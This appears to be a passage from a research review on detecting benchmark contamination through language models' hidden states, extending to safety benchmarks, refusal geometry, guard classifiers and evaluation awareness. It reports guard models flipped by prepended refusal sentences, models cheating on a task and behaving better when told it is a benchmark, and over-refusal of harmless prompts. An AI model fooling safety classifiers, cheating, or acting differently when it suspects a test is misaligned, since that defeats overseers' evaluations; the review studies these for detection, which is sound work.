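$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - B_\ell), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

Suppose a model has three layers, weighted −1, 0 and 1. If the accuracies at these layers are 52%, 55% and 58%, accuracy rises by 6 points. If the baseline accuracies are 51%, 53% and 55%, the baseline rises by 4 points, so $T$ is 2 points. Adding the same amount to the accuracy at every layer would not change $T$.

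The reasoning is that differences in wording can already be detected in the input embeddings, while a memory of the item can appear only after the model has processed the text. The baseline is needed because differences in wording can also become easier to detect in later layers.

For step 7, if $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a value at least as large as $T$, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$. Each shuffle requires fitting new classifiers, which would normally be slow, but Braun uses ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. Once that matrix is computed, each shuffle takes about a millisecond. This reduces the estimated time for 2,000 shuffles at one layer from 1.9 hours to a few seconds.

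### Why the vectors come from before the answer

If the text includes the correct answer, the hidden state after that answer can reflect how well the answer matches the model's prediction. A classifier can then use the state to estimate whether the model would have answered correctly, which measures competence rather than familiarity with the item.

Differences in accuracy can confound the test even when the two sets are equally difficult. Suppose a model would get 60% of either set right without a leak, and the leak raises its accuracy on the suspect items to 90%. A classifier that labels an item as suspect whenever the model gets it right would be correct for 90% of the suspect items and 40% of the reference items, an average of 65%. It would have detected only the gap in scores, which the auditor already knew about, when the auditor wanted independent evidence of what caused the gap.

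If the suspect items are easier, the same classifier would wrongly detect contamination in a clean model. Liu and colleagues' classifier could have both problems, because it uses the model's state after the whole item and a question about whether the item is correct.

Stopping before the answer reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. The model predicts the first token of its answer at the last token of the question, so its state there should contain some information about its confidence. Braun also cites earlier evidence that internal states partly indicate whether a model will answer correctly. The classifier could therefore detect confidence before the answer begins, whether it comes from a leak or from an easy question, so the reference items still need to match the suspect items in difficulty.

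### Simpler versions that failed in simulations

Braun tested the procedure on artificial vectors with no contamination, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive about one time in twenty. Several simpler versions did much worse:

| Simpler choice | False positive rate | Rate with Braun's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Report how far the hidden-state classifier beats the blind one | 0.03 with 96 control features, 0.99 with 1,200 | 0.025 or lower |
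| Assume that differences in the text are equally visible at every layer | Up to 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Resample the items without retraining the classifier | Up to 0.09 | 0.020 to 0.025 |
| Estimate the baseline from half as many items | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The first failure is the most surprising, because adding control features can make the control weaker. A classifier with more features has to estimate more weights from the same items. In the simulation, the blind classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0% as Braun added features, so the hidden-state classifier beat it by a wider margin even though the hidden states had not changed. Measuring how much that margin rises across layers avoids this problem, because the blind classifier's accuracy is the same at every layer and cancels out.

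In a second simulation, which imitated how a transformer's layers add to one another, differences in the text became harder to detect with depth. Accuracy fell from 75.4% at the embeddings to 65.7% at the last layer. This decline hid any contamination signal unless the test used a baseline. With the baseline, the test detected an artificial signal of strength 1.5 on the simulation's scale 78% of the time. Braun estimates that accuracy has to rise by one or two percentage points between the embeddings and its peak for the test to detect the signal about 80% of the time.

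### Results on real models

Braun then ran the test on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters:

| Items | Model | Accuracy of the blind classifier | Range of the baseline across layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 160M | 85.6% | 29.1 points | No verdict |
| WikiMIA | 410M | 85.5% | 12.6 points | No verdict |
| The Pile, GitHub | Both | 49.0% to 49.4% | 3.1 to 3.9 points | p = 0.96 and 1.00 |
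| The Pile, Wikipedia | Both | 51.7% to 52.1% | 2.7 to 2.9 points | p = 0.94 for both |

On WikiMIA, the baseline varied by up to 29.1 points between layers, so a test that assumed a flat baseline could have given a badly wrong result. Braun drew no conclusion on WikiMIA because the blind classifier could already separate the sets. Across the six tests, the baseline varied more when the text in the sets differed more, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation comes mostly from the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile, and the pattern is slightly reversed among the four Pile tests.

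Braun regards the Pile results as a successful control, since Pythia trained on most of these texts about once and earlier detectors had also found almost nothing. But all four p-values were 0.94 or higher, which is suspiciously high, because p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if there is no signal and the test works properly. The four are not independent, because both models processed the same texts, but even two independent p-values this high would occur less than 1% of the time.

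One possible reason is that the baseline overcorrects. Splitting the reference items by a feature of the text makes the halves somewhat different, even when the suspect and reference items are almost identical. In all four tests the baseline rose with depth, and subtracting it lowered the result. The subtraction could also have removed a weak contamination signal.

The best test used the models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. They had trained on a random part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, so the rest of the same file could serve as reference items. The blind classifier had an accuracy of 50.8% to 51.5%. Braun tested two levels of exposure, using either the opening question alone or the full record:

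| Copies in the training data | Text used | $T$ | p with a fixed baseline | p with the baseline's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The third row looks like a detection until the variance of the baseline is included. The baseline depends on a partly random split of the reference items, and the original test treated it as an exact number. Braun repeated the split eight times and found that the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. For the third row the ratio was 1.31, so the combined standard deviation is larger than the original one by a factor of

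$$\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$$

A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above zero. Dividing 2.43 by 1.65 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, close to Braun's 0.0745.

This result was also doubtful because the signal was weaker with 50 copies than with 7 and changed sign when Braun used only the question. Braun concluded that none of the four tests showed contamination.

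### Limits of the null result

Oren and colleagues' order test clearly detected every test set that appeared at least ten times in the training data, so the items did leave a trace in the model. Braun's method therefore missed contamination that token probabilities revealed. However, the order test uses the sequence of the items in the file, while Braun's method checks each item separately for a trace.

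The null result covers few conditions. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and memorization generally increases with model size. Only one benchmark had repeated items with an exactly matched reference set. Braun plans to insert a benchmark between 0 and 32 times to find how many copies are needed before the test begins to work, but has not yet run these experiments. Without them, the null result can't be used to set an upper limit on exposure.

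The method can also miss some kinds of signal. A linear classifier may miss a pattern that a more flexible one would find. If the weights rise steadily with depth, $T$ can miss a signal that appears in the middle layers and then fades. With the weights −1, 0 and 1 from the earlier example, accuracies of 50%, 60% and 50% give a rise of zero, although the middle layer separates the sets better than chance. Such a pattern is plausible because Yan and colleagues' evidence about stored answers pointed to layers before the last third of the network.

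### Loss of the signal after reinforcement learning

A signal can also disappear when a model undergoes more training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a random half of the questions from each of several benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. The other half served as non-members. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of each question and response, following Liu and colleagues' general approach. They tested it on the fifth of the items that they had held out, before and after the model had further reinforcement learning on unrelated problems:

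| Benchmark | AUC after fine-tuning | AUC after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.800 | 0.458 |
| Minerva Math | 0.601 | 0.496 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.589 | 0.566 |
| Average | 0.663 | 0.507 |

When the reinforcement-learning data included the leaked questions, the average AUC was almost the same, at 0.505.

Nearly three quarters of the total fall comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the held-out fifth contains only about 40 questions. With so few questions, the AUC of a useless detector would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09. The change on OlympiadBench is small enough to be chance. The hidden-state result is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, but output-based detectors also got worse. Over six benchmarks, the AUC of a detector based on average log-probability fell from 0.755 to 0.613. For a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell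 from 0.853 to 0.680.

The random split rules out systematic differences in date, topic and difficulty, but not the competence problem. The hidden states come from the end of the response, so before reinforcement learning the classifier may have detected that the model was better at answering the leaked questions, or more confident about them.

The contaminated model's scores were still inflated after reinforcement learning on unrelated problems, even though the signal had weakened. It averaged 45.6% across the six benchmarks, while a model that went through the same two stages without the leaked questions averaged 40.5%. An auditor who found no signal in the contaminated model would have been wrong to conclude that its scores were fair.

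Gwak and colleagues report better results after reinforcement learning, with AUCs for LaRA of 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54 on three models. The timing of exposure could explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues leaked the items during fine-tuning and looked for the trace after a later training stage, whereas LaRA's members came from the reinforcement-learning data itself, so no later training could have weakened the trace. Timing cannot explain all of the difference, because Wang and colleagues' classifier also failed when reinforcement learning included the leaked questions.

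The other differences make it hard to say which method is better. Differences in date and source between LaRA's members and non-members could have raised its AUC. LaRA also measures how a question's vectors change when its text is changed, which a classifier that uses one vector per item cannot do. Running LaRA on Wang and colleagues' models, with the same random halves, would compare the two methods directly.

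### Applying the controls to intrinsic dimension

None of these tests measured the intrinsic dimension of seen and unseen items. The design below is an inference from their results, not a published method.

Braun's null result is weak evidence about dimension. A linear classifier detects whether two sets of vectors lie in different places, while dimension describes how the vectors within each set vary. For example, points on a circle and points filling the disc inside it have the same centre, so no straight line separates them well, but the circle has dimension 1 and the disc has dimension 2. Memorization could similarly change the dimension of a set of vectors without helping a linear classifier separate seen items from unseen ones.

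The same example shows that a blind classifier is not enough to check a comparison of dimension. The classifier might do no better than chance at telling two sets of questions apart even when one set is much more repetitive than the other. An auditor would also have to compare the dimensions of the two sets in a model that has seen neither.

A random split of the benchmark before training would again be the cleanest design. If that is impossible, the auditor has to match the suspect and reference items as closely as possible:

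- **Length.** Each suspect item needs a reference item with about the same number of tokens and the same prompt format.
- **Difficulty.** One measure is the share of clean models that answer the item correctly. Another is the item's perplexity under a reference model, which *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) used to compare members and non-members within five levels of difficulty. The audited model's own accuracy is unsuitable, because a leak would change it.
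- **Topic.** The two sets need the same mix of subjects and question templates. Shi and colleagues matched vocabulary by searching for the group of members whose word frequencies were closest to those of the non-members, while keeping the number of texts equal and the total number of tokens almost equal.

Both clouds should contain the same number of items, with one vector per item from the last token before the answer.

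Matching will be imperfect, so the auditor should also measure both sets in a clean model, ideally one with the same architecture and nearly the same training data. If $\hat d_S$ and $\hat d_R$ are the estimated dimensions of the suspect and reference items, the quantity to test at each layer is

$$D = \left(\hat d_S - \hat d_R\right)_{\text{audited}} - \left(\hat d_S - \hat d_R\right)_{\text{clean}}$$

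Suppose the suspect items and the comparison items have dimensions of 9.0 and 10.5 in the audited model, and 9.6 and 10.4 in the clean model, which never saw the suspect items. The difference is 1.5 in the audited model and 0.8 in the clean one, so only the remaining 0.7 could be an effect of exposure.

To test whether 0.7 could be due to chance, the auditor can flip a coin for each matched pair and swap the two labels on heads. The auditor applies the same swaps to both models and recalculates $D$ each round. This accounts for the variance of the correction, a source of variation Braun's original test left out. If 29 of 999 rounds give a difference at least as large in either direction, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. Counting both directions matters because memorization raised dimension in some studies and lowered it in others.

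Testing 30 layers and reporting the best one would produce many false positives. The auditor should either choose a layer in advance or account for having searched all of them. To do the latter, the auditor divides each layer's difference by its usual variation under label swapping and records the largest result in each round. The largest result from the real data, scaled the same way, then has to exceed nearly all of those. Swapping labels does not change the distances between vectors, so the auditor can calculate them once and, in each round, only has to find each item's nearest neighbours within its new group.

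Sample size is likely to be the main obstacle. For two sets of $n$ items with a true dimension of about $d$, the standard error of the difference between two TwoNN estimates is roughly

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 times this standard error. At a dimension of 10, that difference is 3.1 for sets of 164 items and 1.3 for sets of 1,000. Detecting a difference of 0.5 with the same probability would take about 6,300 items in each set, more than most benchmarks contain. Subtracting the clean model's estimates could increase or reduce the error, depending on how strongly the two models' estimates are correlated.

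These figures assume that every suspect item leaked. If only some did, the difference would probably be smaller. The auditor should therefore first run the test on models trained on the items a known number of times, for example 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the test does not detect 16 copies in those models, a null result on the audited model cannot rule out that it trained on 16 copies.

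## Safety evaluations and learned refusal patterns

The contamination tests described so far apply to questions that each have their own answer. Many safety evaluations instead give a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. The right response is nearly the same for every request, so a model with some basis for deciding when to refuse can score well without storing an answer to any particular one.

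It may have learned the wording of known test prompts, which is memorization. It may have learned a surface cue, such as a word that is common in harmful requests. This is a shallow form of generalization, because the cue also works on unseen prompts that contain it. Or it may have learned a general policy that depends on what the person wants and what harm could follow. Refusal based on wording or a cue is rote refusal, and it looks the same as a sound policy until someone changes the prompts:

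| Basis for refusing | Known test prompt | Same request, reworded | Harmless prompt with similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known wording | Refuses | Often answers | Answers, unless the wording is very close |
| Surface cue | Refuses | Refuses only if the cue is still there | Wrongly refuses |
| General policy | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Some harmless questions look harmful because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench measure how often models wrongly refuse questions like this.

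### Why compression is ambiguous here

If a model is about to refuse many different requests with the same opening words, the last-token vectors of those requests must all produce the same prediction, so they may end up close together in the late layers. This would resemble neural collapse, which occurred even with random labels. Taking the vectors from before the answer, as Braun does, helps less here because the refusal may already be determined by then.

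Consider two hypothetical models and a public benchmark of 500 harmful prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public prompts refused | 98% | 98% |
| Participation ratio of the public prompts, last layer | 6 | 6 |
| Reworded prompts refused | 96% | 51% |
| Harmless look-alikes wrongly refused | 3% | 38% |

Model A has a general refusal policy, while model B refuses in response to familiar wording and cues. Their hidden states are equally compressed on the public prompts, so the participation ratio cannot distinguish the models. Measuring hidden states on the reworded prompts might distinguish them, but anyone who has run those prompts can count the refusals instead.

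The refusal rate also affects the measure directly. Suppose that the vectors of refused prompts and of answered prompts each have a variance of 1 in 50 directions, and that the centres of the two groups are 10 apart. If the model refuses a share $q$ of the prompts, the axis between the centres gains a variance of $v = 100\,q(1-q)$, and the participation ratio of the whole cloud is

$$\frac{(50+v)^2}{49+(1+v)^2}$$

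The participation ratio is 50 if the model refuses every prompt, about 23 if it refuses 90%, and 7.8 if it refuses half. A clean benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless prompts could look far more compressed than one with only harmful prompts. TwoNN would change much less, since a vector's nearest neighbours are usually in its own group. To control for this, an auditor could match the two sets on refusal rate, measured in clean models.

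### Safety classifiers misled by refusal phrases

The clearest evidence of a shortcut comes from guard models, classifiers that check whether a prompt or a response is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guards. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data could learn that refusal language means a response is safe, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

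Feng and colleagues tested this on nine guards from six families. They took responses that human labels marked as harmful, added a short refusal sentence at the start, and left the rest unchanged. A response counted as flipped if the guard had originally called it harmful and at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that contained no refusal, one of which stated that Paris is the capital of France. These are the results for the five guards with known training data, as percentages of all the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, a set with 282 of them:

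| Guard | Training data | Caught before the change | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

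When a refusal sentence was added, WildGuard-7B changed its verdict on more than half of the harmful responses it had caught (37.7 out of 67.4). The rate with control sentences was 0.7%, so adding just any sentence does not explain the change. The developers of Aegis2 had added 5,200 safe responses with more varied wording, and the guards trained on it reacted only slightly more to refusal sentences than to the controls.

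WildGuard-7B had by far the larger weakness, but the ordinary benchmark score did not reveal it. On the unmodified test, its F1 score was 75.9, slightly higher than the first Nemotron guard's 74.0.

The link to the training data is only an association, because the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. Smaller versions of the same guard were generally more vulnerable, so data is not the only factor. Training one base model on balanced and unbalanced versions of the same dataset would be a better test.

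Feng and colleagues also searched seven of the guards for the attention heads and neurons that produced the shortcut, then switched them off. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of these components, depending on the guard, and reduced the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. Among the five guards that also label refusals, the F1 score for recognizing real refusals changed by at most 2.1 points, so the shortcut seems to depend partly on different components from those that recognize refusals. But to find the components behind the shortcut, they used 300 examples on which they already knew it worked. They did not discover the shortcut from the shape of the hidden states or measure dimension.

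A membership detector would miss this problem too, because the shortcut also works on responses the guards have never seen.

### Evidence of contaminated safety benchmarks

There is less direct evidence that safety benchmarks have leaked into training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the training data was contaminated with public prompts.

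The gap is much too large to be chance, but the two sets were not matched. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with 500 of the public ones. This explains little of the gap, because even if Qwen3Guard classified all 500 correctly, it must still have caught about 85% of the harmful public prompts. The difference in style matters more. Young wrote the new prompts to present requests in ways that the public sets mostly don't, so a guard that had never seen the public sets might also have found the new prompts harder. Rewording the public prompts while keeping their type fixed would separate the effect of style from the effect of having seen those prompts before.

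Zawalski and colleagues' output-based check, CoDeC, gave one model an unusually high score on RewardBench v1, which tests models that judge responses and includes a safety portion. They treat such outliers as a reason for caution about a model's accuracy on the benchmark.

No study appears to have tested intrinsic dimension as a sign of contamination on a safety benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends validating internal indicators before using them as safety metrics. Validating intrinsic dimension would have to start with a model deliberately trained on a random half of a safety benchmark.

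### What shapes refusal geometry

The wording of refusals in training data can affect representation geometry even if no test prompts leak into that data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this effect in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a small open model. Training on refusals with repetitive openings was associated with refusal features that occupied few dimensions. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the changes training made to the model's activations. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, if the squared singular values are 4, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 6/4, or 1.5.

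A developer who always starts refusals with the same phrase may get more compressed refusal features than one who varies the phrasing, even if both use the same harmful requests and neither model has seen the benchmark. The evidence comes from a case study of one model with about a billion parameters, and it measured changes in activations rather than a cloud of test items. Still, it gives a specific reason not to treat low rank as a sign of memorized prompts.

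Models also don't represent all refusals the same way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four matched prompts and the hidden states of six models at the final prompt token. At every layer, the two kinds of refusal prompt were less similar to each other than their matched control prompts were.

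*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, with the safety categories closer to one another than to refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet moving the hidden states along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Two refusals can therefore have different internal representations and still involve a similar change in behaviour. A benchmark that covers several categories may also have a higher dimension than one that covers a single category, even if the model has had the same exposure to both.

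Comparing known and reworded prompts is also difficult because hidden states can reflect a prompt's wording. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) illustrates this with 108 matched sets of three differently worded prompts. A classifier that assigned each hidden state to the nearest average identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, including layer 1. A direction for predicting whether the model would refuse did not exceed an AUC of 0.95 until layer 31, and it reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

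A classifier trained to separate a public benchmark from reworded versions could thus reach nearly perfect accuracy from wording alone. Repeating the comparison on a model that was not trained on the benchmark would reveal the problem, as matched controls do for other benchmarks.

### Recognizing an item and recognizing a test

A model can recognize a test item if it has stored that prompt or a close variant, but it can also infer that it is being evaluated from a prompt it has never seen. Angulo and colleagues do not count this second ability, usually called evaluation awareness, as a type of contamination because it gives the model no information about the answer. That is reasonable for a mathematics test, but in a safety test the desired response is often obvious once the model knows it is being tested. A model could therefore get a high score without any leaked items by behaving well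 only during evaluations.

Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test. This does not mean that Mythos concluded each time that it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

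A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The task was the same in both conditions, so recognition of the task itself cannot explain the drop. But peralice tested only one added line in one environment over a couple of days, and calls the results very tentative.

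A detector could classify a hidden state as familiar because the prompt leaked into the training data, or because a new multiple-choice question resembles the thousands of test questions that the model has seen. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test by its task format from recognizing it by recalling a known benchmark such as GSM8K. A model that remembers a GSM8K problem may also infer from it that it is being tested, so memorization and test recognition can occur together.

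An auditor can separate them by varying exposure and appearance independently:

| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Item in the training data | Leaked prompt in its published format | Leaked prompt within an ordinary conversation |
| Item not in the training data | New prompt in the same format | New prompt within an ordinary conversation |

If the measure differs between the rows by a similar amount in both columns, exposure is the more likely cause. If it differs mainly between the columns, the detector is responding to how much the prompt looks like a test.

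*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses a similar design to check linear classifiers that detect evaluation awareness. Researchers usually train these classifiers on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in format as well as purpose. The study adds the two missing combinations, which are conversational test items and real user requests that a language model has rewritten in a strict benchmark format. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that the usual classifiers mainly track format, but that training on pairs in which format and purpose vary independently recovers a real signal of purpose.

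Changing the format will not always hide a safety test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model's awareness of being tested that is caused by the environment and awareness that is caused by the task. Awareness caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many high-stakes tasks probably do not occur in current use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the request alone. The "ordinary use" column may therefore be impossible to fill for the most serious risks.

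Anthropic already looks for test recognition in models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The method also targets test recognition in general, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether the model had seen the particular scenario.

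### Who could test closed models

Only the developers of the leading closed models, and those they give access, can examine the models' hidden states. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on November 16, 2026 with the outside assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They are the most plausible candidates to run tests on the hidden states of OpenAI's models, though each could do so only if the tests fell within its agreed scope.

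Two of the projects come close to the subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work testing how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. Access during training would be especially useful, because an assessor could compare the model's representations of the same prompts before and after it trained on them. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, so it has relevant expertise.

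An assessor working inside the company may still lack the necessary access, which would include hidden states, a way to search the training data for test prompts, and an earlier version of the model. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that it falls short of that promise. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which would matter for a negative result because readers would need to know which layers, data and model versions the team could examine.

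A developer could also let outside auditors measure representation geometry without giving them the weights. An auditor can calculate both the TwoNN estimate and the participation ratio from just the distances between items. OpenAI, for example, could run an auditor's prompts and return a table of distances for each layer. The auditor would then have to trust that the distances came from the right model, or have an embedded assessor confirm it.
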